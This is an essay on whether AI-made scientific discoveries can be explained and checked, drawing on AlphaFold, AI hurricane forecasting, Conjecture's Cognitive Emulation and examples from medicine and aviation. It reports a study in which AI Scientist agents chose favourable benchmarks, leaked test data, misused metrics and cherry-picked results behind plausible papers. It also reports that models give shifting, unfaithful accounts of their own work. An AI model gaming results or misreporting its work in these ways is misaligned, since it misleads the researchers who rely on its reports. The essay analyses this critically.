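# Can Scientific Discoveries Made with AI Be Explained to Humans and Checked by Them?

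## What it means to explain a discovery and what it means to check it

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins and the paths of storms, to search for new drugs and proofs, and increasingly to run whole research projects and write up the results. Some of this work has produced major results. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold, a family of Google DeepMind programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and a neural network has helped mathematicians find a new theorem about knots.

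Human scientists who report a result can usually explain how they reached it and why others should believe it. An AI system may supply only the result, or add an account that does not match what the system did. People who want to rely on such a result therefore need to know whether anyone can explain it and whether anyone can check it. A result can be easy to check but hard to explain, or the reverse.

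### Neural networks and opacity

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called parameters or weights, and there may be billions of them. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them all together, in small steps, until the outputs match a large set of known examples. A single parameter is therefore not a fact or a rule that somebody wrote down, and reading it gives no reason to believe the output.

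The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that these networks are transparent in a purely mathematical sense, because every weight can be inspected. But people generally lack an interpretation that connects the weights to the thing the network models. In a simple statistical formula such as a linear regression, each coefficient belongs to a named quantity, such as rainfall or age, so a reader can see how much that quantity contributes. Publishing a network does not supply this kind of interpretation. For example, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company was open-sourcing its cyclone model, which lets outsiders run and test the model but does not give them the reasons for its forecasts.

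A system is *opaque* if people cannot follow the parts of its route from input to output that matter for deciding whether to believe the output. Philosophers have offered several finer definitions. Opaque systems are often informally called "black boxes". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains a black box as a model whose inputs and outputs people can see without seeing why one leads to the other. The paper notes that a company can also create a black box by keeping its software secret. The opacity that matters most for science comes from complexity, and it affects developers as much as everyone else.

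### Checkable, explicable and legible

A result is *checkable* if people can establish that it is correct using a procedure they have reason to trust, even if they don't understand why it holds. A result is *explicable* if a competent person can follow a true account of why it holds.

Weather forecasts can be checked without being explained. In early October 2026 Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. Conventional forecasting models had at first predicted a track further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). A model could get one storm right by luck, so forecasters measure the distance between where it placed each storm and where the storm actually went, and average the results. Every year the US National Hurricane Center publishes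 a report on the accuracy and possible biases of its own forecasts and of the models behind them (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, 2025). In the 2025 Atlantic season Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks most accurately, and the Center's official forecast came second (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). The model was ahead again in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific through early September 2026 (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

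People could draw up these rankings without an explanation of how the model produced its forecasts, and there may be no explanation that a person could use. Michigan Public (2025) quoted James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, as saying that AI models of this kind contain no knowledge of physics and rely on patterns in historical records too subtle for a person to extract. A meteorologist may still be able to use the winds around a storm to explain its path afterwards, but people could check the forecast even though it came without such an explanation.

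The reverse also happens. Belinda Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, describes a study in which Luo and colleagues evaluated two open-source "AI Scientist" systems, which carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Luo and colleagues found four kinds of fault:

- the system picked test problems that favoured its method;
- the data for training overlapped with the data for testing;
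- the system misused measures of performance;
- it selected the best-looking result after the fact.

A paper with any of these faults can still explain clearly and plausibly why its method works. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss the fault, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code of the whole run to detect it. The reader could therefore understand the explanation without being able to tell from it whether the result was right.

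The logs helped because they made the work more *legible*. A process is legible if its steps can be written down so that someone who did not carry them out can inspect and question them. A good laboratory notebook makes an experiment legible. Legibility is a property of the process, not the result, and it does not guarantee either of the other two properties. For example, a legible experiment may produce a reliable measurement that no theory explains.

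### Three things that "explaining an AI discovery" can mean

If a network predicts the shape of a protein and a laboratory confirms the prediction, a request for an explanation is ambiguous.

Someone who asks for an explanation of a predicted protein structure may want to know why the result is true of the world, that is, why this chain of amino acids (the units that make up proteins) folds into this shape. Biochemists have had part of the answer since Christian Anfinsen proposed, more than six decades ago, that under suitable conditions the sequence contains all the information needed to reach the final shape. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a predicted structure gives the endpoint of folding but leaves out the pathway and the speed. It does not show how the chain reaches that shape so quickly when an enormous number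 of arrangements are possible, or how a mutation makes folding go wrong. One family of theories describes many alternative routes down a rugged energy "funnel", while another describes a sequence of stable intermediate pieces. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) still calls the matter a central unsolved problem of biology. AlphaFold can therefore predict a shape correctly even though nobody can fully explain why the protein folds that way.

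The person asking may instead want to know how the system reached the result, which researchers investigate by experimenting on the network. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied three protein-folding networks. They ran one protein containing a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a tight turn) and another containing a helix, copied the network's internal numbers from the first run into the matching region of the second, and checked whether the predicted helix turned into a hairpin. They also did the reverse. In ESMFold, one of the three, copying at every stage of the network's central part worked in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. When they copied at one stage at a time, copying the numbers that describe individual amino acids worked at early stages, and copying the numbers that describe pairs of amino acids worked at later ones. From this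 and further tests they concluded that the networks first pass chemical information such as electric charge into the pair description, and then build up distances and contacts there. These findings partly explain how the networks reach their predictions, but *Structure, Not Sequence*, a later study of ESMFold from October 2026, states that verifying that the network's computation agrees with the underlying science is still out of reach.

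Finally, people may ask why the system is reliable, and so why they should believe its next answer before a laboratory has tested it. Part of the answer is a record of fair tests. Every two years, protein researchers hold a blind trial, known as CASP, in which participants predict structures that have not yet been released. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate in the 2020 round than earlier systems. A track record alone is weak evidence, since new cases may differ from old ones. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Charles Rathkopf (2025) describes other grounds for relying on AlphaFold 3, which sometimes invents a compact structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers added a component that estimates the error in each part of a prediction, and tested the resulting confidence scores on proteins absent from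 the data used to train the part that generates structures. Low scores did identify the stretches without a fixed shape. A biologist can thus learn which parts of a prediction to treat with caution without knowing how the network computed them. However, this assurance covers only what has been tested. Mo cites an analysis of 74 structures of one family of cell receptors in which AlphaFold 3 got the overall architecture right but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to the receptors, and another study that found errors in predictions with high confidence scores.

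Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that researchers can know that a network is reliable and understand how it operates without having learned how nature operates. To judge reliability, researchers compare the outputs of the trained network, *h*, with the outcomes of the true relation in nature, *f*. To judge whether an explanation of the network, *g*, is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the network really does, they compare *g* with *h*. Neither comparison includes the inner workings of *f*. Two processes can produce the same outcomes in different ways, so researchers could get perfect results on both comparisons and still not know how *f* works.

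By this argument, a two-stage computation in one of the folding networks is not, on its own, evidence that real proteins fold in two stages. Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for someone who only wants predictions, and that a faithful account of a network can suggest hypotheses about nature, provided that scientists test them with outside theory or experiments. Their position seems right, and it matters in practice because people can easily mistake a persuasive account of how a network works for a finding in biology.

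### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how an idea arises and why others should accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces this distinction to the nineteenth century. The two sides later became known as the context of discovery and the context of justification.

The usual example is the German chemist August Kekulé. In 1890, at a celebration of his theory of benzene, he recalled dozing by the fire and seeing atoms twist like snakes until one seized its own tail. He said he spent the rest of the night working out the idea that benzene's six carbon atoms form a closed ring. Some scholars doubt the story. In *It Began with a Daydream*, the historian Alan Rocke is inclined to believe it, but he grants that nobody can document a private mental event and that Kekulé's memory may have been wrong.

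As Rocke explains, one could draw more than 200 structures for a molecule with six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, so a proposal was worth little without evidence that favoured it over the others. Kekulé's evidence for a ring came from counting isomers, which are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements. If all six places on the ring are alike, replacing one hydrogen atom with a chlorine atom can give only one compound. Replacing two can give three, because the second chlorine may sit next to the first, one place further along, or directly opposite. An open chain, as Sutton notes in the magazine *Chemistry World*, should give two compounds after a single replacement. Chemists found one compound after a single replacement and three after two replacements, which matches the ring.

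If Kekulé remembered correctly, he had his vision early in 1862, when chemists believed that benzene came in two forms, which would have counted heavily against the ring. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that they had been mistaken, and he published in 1865. The evidence for the idea had changed, but its origin had not. Publishing the argument also allowed critics to find a weakness in it. If single and double bonds alternate around the ring, two neighbouring chlorine atoms should give two distinct compounds, depending on which kind of bond lies between them. Kekulé replied in 1872 that the bonds continually change places.

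An unexplained origin is normally harmless because, when the justification is public, other people can examine it, repeat it and object to it without knowing where the idea came from. Duede shows the same pattern in a collaboration between mathematicians and Google DeepMind on knots. The researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its "signature", from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, which persuaded them that the signature and the measurements were connected. They identified the three measurements that most affected the network's predictions and made a conjecture, which failed on specially constructed cases. They then proved a revised version. The proof does not use the network, so the network's opacity does not weaken the theorem.

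The question is harder when the network's output is itself the finding, as with a protein structure that no laboratory has measured. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi argues that black-box systems should have no role in justification. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined in practice, and Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method when other methods independently check its results.

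### What there is to check

The justification people can reasonably ask for depends on what the AI system contributed. The last row of the table covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out long series of steps, such as writing and running code, without a person directing each step.

| Contribution | Example | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | A proof of a conjecture about prime numbers | That the statement proved is the one people meant, and that each step follows from what comes before |
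| A prediction | The path of a hurricane, the shape of a protein | That it agrees with an observation that played no part in training; until one exists, that the system has done well on similar cases |
| A proposed object | A molecule intended as a drug | That chemists can make it, and that in tests it has the intended effect without unacceptable harm |
| A research report by an agent | A paper on a new machine-learning method | That the agent ran the experiments it describes, that the comparisons were fair, and that the conclusions follow from the data |

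Some discoveries are much harder to check than others. A computer can check a proof if it is written in a suitable form. People can check a hurricane forecast by waiting a few days, but by then it is too late to help anyone decide whether to evacuate. A drug candidate needs laboratory work and eventually trials in patients. The number of results can also make checking difficult. AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million protein structures, far more than laboratories can test, and Mo asks how to choose which ones to validate.

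A research report poses an additional problem because it also makes claims about how the research was done. It states that an agent ran certain experiments and implies that the agent did not leave out many others that it ran. Another laboratory can learn whether the effect is real by repeating the main experiment, but it can't learn how many failed attempts preceded the published one without a record made during the work.

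## Are ordinary technologies trusted because someone can explain every part?

People rely every day on machines they can't explain. A common reason for not worrying about this is that an engineer designed each part and knew why it would work. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, turned this idea into an argument about how people should build AI. He co-founded EleutherAI, which released some of the earliest open-source language models, and later Conjecture, an AI safety company. If his argument is sound, opaque systems depart unnecessarily from the way people have always done engineering.

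### The computer and the chain behind it

Leahy set out the argument in June 2023 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in an interview with Spencer Greenberg titled *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* He said he did not really know how the computer in front of him worked, but that there was "an unbroken chain of human reasoning" that explained why it did. He could ask an Apple engineer to take him through the processor's blueprint, read a book on the physics of transistors, and look at the operating system's source code. Hardly anyone would do this, but at every point there would be an explanation that a person could follow. A *chain of explanation*, in this sense, is a series of accounts, each understood by some person, that together explain why an artefact or a result works.

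The argument has five steps:

1. No one person understands a whole computer.
2. The people who made it, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them at companies such as Apple, TSMC and Foxconn, had to explain their parts to one another in order to work together.
3. Every step was therefore simple enough for a human being to understand and pass on.
4. Computers are among the most powerful products of science, so people can do powerful science by explicable steps.
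5. Engineers could therefore build AI systems that work by such steps.

To support the claim about working together, Leahy said that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, use imprecise words, and need paper for any sum with long numbers, so whatever they communicate to each other must be simple. When Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain, Leahy agreed but replied that most science happens on paper, between people and in institutions.

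Leahy called the computer an existence proof. People developed this very capable technology through steps they could explain, which refutes the claim that powerful science must involve steps beyond human understanding. It does not show that people can reach every discovery by explicable steps, or that an AI system confined to such steps would be as good as one that is not, and Leahy did not claim that it does. He thought a species whose children inherited their parents' memories might do science by leaps that nobody could teach to a human, and he expected neural networks to learn such leaps unless engineers prevented it.

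### A causal trace and a plausible story

Leahy objected to the kind of explanation language models give when asked about what they did. Suppose someone who cannot program asks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to write a program. The program may do what the person wanted, something else, or something malicious. The person can ask for an explanation of the code and will get a plausible one. But if the person deletes the explanation and asks again, Leahy said, the model will often give a completely different account of why it did what it did.

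If two accounts of how the model arrived at its code are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. But a model could repeat the same false account every time, so consistency would not show that an account is true. Researchers have since run experiments that test models' written reasoning more directly.

Leahy wanted an AI system to supply a *causal trace* instead, a record of the steps that actually produced a result. For a computer program, the trace would list the decisions the system made and the evidence and reasoning behind each one. A user could "double-click" on any decision to see what it rested on, and keep going until they reached a cited fact or a logical step they could judge.

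Suppose a system proposes a molecule as a drug because one end of it should fit into a pocket on a certain protein. A chemist opens this step in the trace and finds the shape of the pocket. The shape might come from a laboratory measurement, which other people can repeat, or from the output of a neural network, which the chemist can't trace any further. Either way, the chemist learns what kind of support the proposal has and where to test it. The trace doesn't guarantee that the proposal is right, because a system can faithfully record a bad inference. But unlike a plausible story, the trace records the work itself, so a person who finds a mistake in the trace has found a mistake in the work.

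### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture had published a design based on these ideas in February 2023, under the name Cognitive Emulation. The company wanted systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It wanted to emulate the logic of human reasoning in an artefact that people could understand directly, rather than copy the brain. An older idea, which the economist Robin Hanson wrote about, is to simulate a particular person's brain in a computer. People might trust such a simulation because they trusted the person and the copying process, but they still wouldn't understand its inner workings.

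The company Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. Most modern machine learning is Magic by this definition, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but engineers would keep it to a minimum and record where and why they had used it. The company compared this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain errors in handling memory. Programmers who need to bypass that protection must mark the section of code "unsafe", so that others know where to look when something goes wrong.

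In Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which appeared that July, the company listed four things that its engineers would avoid:

- *Unlimited scaling.* They would build libraries of routines at a human level of ability, supported by small models for particular purposes, and would not rely on the most intelligent model possible.
- *Autonomous agents, or swarms of them.* A person would stay involved in the work.
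- *Large black boxes.* They would divide human reasoning into explicit parts and use the most specific model that could handle each part.
- *Training a whole system from start to finish towards a goal.* The goals and behaviour of such a system come from a process that nobody understands.

Conjecture promised that its Cognitive Emulation systems would be bounded, meaning that people would know the limits of what they could do, but not that they would be aligned. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that an aligned system does what its user really wants even when the user makes a mistake. In his example, a user asks to be shot in the foot. An aligned system refuses and brings him flowers, while a Cognitive Emulation system takes off the whole leg. A careless or malicious user could therefore still do great harm. Conjecture presented the design as a way to replace the risk of systems with the wrong goals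 with the more familiar risk of people misusing a tool.

The limit on ability also restricts what these systems could discover. Leahy said that if the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented a technology, a Cognitive Emulation system could not invent it either. He considered this a safety feature, since some such technologies would be extremely dangerous. Many copies of the system could still do much ordinary research. But they would miss any discovery that depends on reasoning people cannot follow, and the success of AlphaFold suggests that such discoveries are not rare.

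Readers who commented on Conjecture's proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, disagreed about whether it amounted to a plan. One wrote that it sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda, and several asked for a concrete line of work. Another said that researchers had tried to build AI from comprehensible parts before deep learning, with poor results, and doubted that Conjecture could do better. Others thought the idea was reasonable but would come too late, because opaque systems would become dangerous first. A more supportive commenter argued that a proposal with no obvious flaw and little resemblance to other approaches was worth trying, even if it would probably fail.

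One reader objected that dividing a system into parts does not make it interpretable. Somebody has to show, for a specific design, that people can understand both the parts and how they interact. Another reader objected that someone who could look into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics would understand nothing. So even a system that reasons like a human may be understandable only to people with the right training, as physics is.

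The questions about method went largely unanswered in public. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three researchers asked whether the approach could compete with systems that relied on Magic or would work only if governments stopped everyone else from using Magic. The reply promised a post with answers within a couple of weeks, and a commenter later asked whether it was still coming. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* also noted the lack of details and plans. Conjecture said it withheld technical details because most other developers were racing to build systems as powerful and general as possible.

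*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) contains the fullest public account of what Conjecture built. The company had released Tactics, a platform for writing and running small programs that call a language model, and CTAC, a programming language for such programs. Leahy and Alfour described CTAC as an early proof of concept. Cognitive Emulation was the last of the five phases in their roadmap. They reported that they had already done a fair amount of work on it, but left explaining what human cognition is, and how to achieve it, for later.

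The roadmap also contains some evidence on the objection about parts. Leahy and Alfour discuss Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs, or "skills", and reusing them in later ones. Anyone who knows the programming language can read these skills, which makes them easier to understand than the model's weights. Some had a clear purpose, such as making a chest, but others were narrow and overlapping, including a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour concluded that a large collection of readable parts becomes unmanageable unless engineers impose a good structure on it.

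In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, as its US director. The last step of his argument, from human engineering to AI, therefore remains untested, though the closure does not refute the design, since companies close for many reasons. The earlier steps concern existing technologies, so they can be checked against history.

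### Gaps in the chain

People don't always have to explain their parts to one another to work together. A company that puts a processor into a laptop needs to know what the processor does, how much power it draws and how hot it may get. The supplier can state all of this in a specification without explaining why it is true. People can even work together using a component that nobody fully understands, provided that it behaves the same way every time.

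Chip manufacturing, which is part of Leahy's own example, has relied on processes that engineers could not fully explain. *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (McDonald, 1998) describes how Intel moved a manufacturing process from the factory that developed it to others. Engineers used to adapt the process to each new site, and the new factories then had trouble matching the original's results. Intel instead told them to copy everything that might affect the process, down to fine details of the equipment, unless copying was impossible or a change brought an overwhelming advantage. This rule makes sense when engineers cannot tell in advance which differences will matter. Intel's engineers knew a great deal about the physics and chemistry of chips, but they relied on the record of a working factory for what they did not know.

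These gaps are much smaller than the gap in a neural network. Intel's engineers could explain what each stage of manufacture was for, and could investigate any stage if a batch of chips failed. The chain behind a computer is therefore real, but some of its links are evidence that a procedure works rather than explanations of why it works. Conjecture's design would also have allowed such links, since it tolerated some Magic if engineers kept track of it.

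### Relying on experts

A chain of explanation helps someone who cannot follow it only if that person has reason to believe that the links are sound. The philosopher John Hardwig examined this situation in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His main example was a physics experiment to measure the lifetime of a kind of subatomic particle, which resulted in a paper with 99 authors. Physicists in different places had built the equipment, collected the data and analysed separate portions of it, and some of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

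None of these physicists had all the evidence for the result. Hardwig thought this left two options. Either a person can know something without having the evidence, by having good reasons to believe that others have it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any member. He preferred to say that people can rationally defer to experts, and that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would usually end up with worse beliefs.

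Leahy's owner of a computer is in the same position as one of the 99 authors. But on Hardwig's account, the owner's trust rests on having reason to think that an engineer could explain the computer and would have noticed if the explanation were wrong, even though the owner has not heard it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this depends on the expert's character as well as competence. The expert must be truthful, careful and right about how much he or she knows. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has asked what happens to this trust when nobody understands the instrument that produced the result.

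People are often poor judges of how much they can explain. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) reported twelve studies of this "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. In the first study, 16 graduate students at Yale University rated their understanding of 48 devices and other things on a scale from one to seven. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, such as a zipper, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock or a helicopter, and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. Finally, they read an expert's explanation.

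Many students felt that they understood a device until they had to write down what each part did, and they then rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern among undergraduates, including those at a less selective university. To test whether a general loss of confidence explained the drop, they repeated the procedure with other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell less for facts such as the capitals of countries, and little or not at all for the plots of films or everyday procedures. In a later study, people tended to overrate their understanding most for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see while looking at a device for what they remember about it.

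These experiments measured how well people thought they understood the devices, not how much they trusted them. Still, a student who discovers that she cannot explain a zipper does not stop using zippers. Using them presumably gave her both her confidence in them and the feeling that she understood them. The experiments also support one part of Leahy's proposal, which is to ask people for the explanation itself, one step at a time. Merely asking whether an explanation exists is a poor test, because it doesn't show where they can't continue.

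### Medicines without known mechanisms

Doctors have used many treatments, including general anaesthetics, for decades while knowing that nobody could fully explain how they worked. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient before an operation at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and surgeons in other countries adopted it within months. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes around nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics could also block a firefly protein in a fat-free preparation, and researchers turned their attention to proteins. They have since identified several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics affect, but they still cannot fully explain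 how these effects together cause a loss of consciousness.

Other drugs have similar histories. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane showed only in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, a group of substances involved in pain and inflammation. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Doctors still prescribe it, and the manufacturers state in their official information for US doctors that its mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown.

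*Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané, Vincent Setola and colleagues, 2012) estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism of action. A target is the molecule in the body to which a drug binds. Even these figures may overstate how much people can explain, because knowing a drug's target doesn't fully explain how the drug works. For example, the most common antidepressants take only hours to block a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, but patients usually need weeks to feel better.

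Doctors can trust these drugs because randomised trials can show that a drug works without showing how. Researchers assign patients by chance to receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, so the two groups should be alike in every other respect, including those that nobody has thought of. If the groups are large enough and one does clearly better, the drug is the likely cause. US law requires a company to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but does not require it to know the mechanism. If the company does not know it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the prescribing information to say so.

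Lithium tablets pose a serious difficulty for the view that people trust technologies because somebody can explain every part. The chemists who make them can explain each stage of manufacture but not the effect on the patient, which is what matters to the person taking them. People can check that effect without being able to explain it.

But a trial or a record of use covers only the kinds of patient and the outcomes that people have looked at. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Many adults had taken it without obvious danger, but their experience didn't show what it would do to an embryo. By the time the company withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, it had caused severe malformations in babies, and the worldwide total eventually passed 10,000.

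An explanation might have warned doctors, but nobody had one. Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues did not identify a protein through which thalidomide causes the malformations until 2010. The FDA had kept the drug off the US market in the early 1960s, and first approved it in 1998, for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy. Regulators could set those conditions without knowing the mechanism because they had learned from the disaster which patients were in danger.

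### How an airliner earns trust

Aircraft certification combines explanation with other grounds for trust more deliberately than most fields do. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model, the manufacturer must show a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the design meets a long list of requirements. The manufacturer provides calculations for some requirements and carries out tests for others. Often it does both, and each checks the other.

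Engineers designing a wing first work out the greatest load it should meet in service. US and European rules require the structure to carry one and a half times that load for at least three seconds without failing. Engineers use a computer model to predict how the wing will bend and where it will break, and then load a real one. When Airbus did this with its A380 in 2006, the wing broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the greatest expected load, just short of the requirement. The model had been nearly right, so the engineers had reason to rely on it when working out how to strengthen the structure, but the test revealed a weakness that their calculations had missed.

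Tests are much less useful for very rare failures. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. At a rate of one per billion hours, this probability falls to 5% after about three billion hours, so engineers would need that many failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) made this point about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

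Engineers get round the problem by reasoning about how the parts fit together. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, either of which can do the job, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. People can measure the failure rate of a single computer, but independence is a claim about the design. The failures are not independent if both computers draw on the same power supply or contain the same programming error. If a shared fault disables both once in ten million hours, the true risk is about a thousand times greater than the calculated one.

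Even separate teams may make related errors. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. To justify multiplying two computers' failure probabilities, engineers therefore have to explain what could make both computers fail together and show how the design prevents it.

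Certification also requires something close to Leahy's causal trace. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers must link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests of that code. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement in this way, which is one reason engineers find it hard to fit neural networks into the existing rules.

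For as long as an aircraft is in service, people collect evidence that further tests the explanations accepted at certification. US manufacturers must report certain faults to the FAA, which can order every operator of a model to inspect or repair it. Pilots, mechanics and others can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, so they don't have to admit errors to the FAA, which could penalise them. Official investigators publish the causes of accidents.

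The law gives manufacturers another reason to be careful and honest. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why explanations need this kind of support. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, originally on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after a sensor gave false readings, killing 346 people. Engineers at Boeing could have explained what MCAS did, and investigators later explained the accidents in detail. But Boeing had overestimated how quickly pilots would recognise the problem and had left the software out of their manuals. Some FAA officials also did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development.

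The 737 MAX had an unbroken chain of explanation in Leahy's sense, since some person understood each part, but the necessary explanations did not reach the people relying on them. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, after prosecutors found that two Boeing pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. The possibility of such a penalty did not prevent the accidents, but it is one reason for a regulator to believe an engineer whose work it cannot repeat.

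### Conditions nobody has met yet

These cases support a weaker premise than Leahy's. Explanation is one source of trust among several, and people have reasonably relied on tests and experience where they had no explanation. A chain is also not enough by itself, since somebody has to examine its links and report what they find. But a good explanation can give people grounds for judging a case that differs from all the earlier ones, which a record of past success cannot do alone.

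The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. One Comet broke up in the air in January 1954 and another in April. The manufacturer had tested a section of the cabin by raising and lowering the pressure inside it many thousands of times, far more often than either aircraft had flown. Investigators at Farnborough in England put a whole Comet into a tank of water and repeated the pressure cycle until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a small crack grow.

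The investigation also explained why the manufacturer's test was so misleading. Engineers had previously put the same test section under much higher pressure to prove its strength. This slightly stretched the metal where the stress was greatest, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet. The number of cycles the section survived was accurate, but it didn't apply to ordinary Comets. Without an understanding of fatigue, nobody had reason to think that the earlier pressure test mattered.

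An explanation can also let people use a technology before it has a track record. Regulators limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest airport, in case one engine fails. They used to permit the longest routes only after the aircraft and its engines had proved reliable in airline service. But the Boeing 777 received permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport when it entered service in 1995. Boeing had studied what had caused engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft, shown how the new design dealt with those causes, and run an extended test programme. The FAA accepted this in place of years of experience with the 777.

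Such explanations can be wrong, so people still have to test them. After Vane's discovery, chemists developed painkillers that blocked only one of the two enzymes that aspirin blocks, hoping to spare the stomach. In 1999 Brendan McAdam, Garret FitzGerald and colleagues found that one such drug reduced a substance that helps to prevent blood clots without reducing another that promotes them, which gave doctors a reason to worry about heart attacks. The following year a trial found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, a drug of the same kind, than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made rofecoxib, suggested that naproxen had protected the second group. The result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found about twice as many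 heart attacks and strokes among those who took the drug.

AI hurricane forecasts raise the same problem because they rely on records of past storms. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest storms (categories 3 to 5) from a weather model's training data. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms accurately and predicted weaker ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A forecaster who knows this has reason to doubt the model when a storm is becoming stronger than any in its training data, and to worry less when a storm is merely unusual for its location. The forecaster can make that judgement without understanding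 every step of the model's computation, as long as they know which differences from the past affect its forecasts.

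## Whether one opaque step undermines a scientific result

Forecasters can inspect most of what goes into a hurricane warning that draws on an AI model. They know where the satellite readings came from, how far off earlier forecasts were and why a storm surge floods a coast, but the model's computation is opaque to them. In much AI-based science, people likewise collect the data and interpret the output, but nobody can follow what the network does in between. Philosophers have argued about such steps for about two decades, starting with computer simulations, which were too long for anyone to check years before neural networks became common in laboratories.

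### What opacity hides

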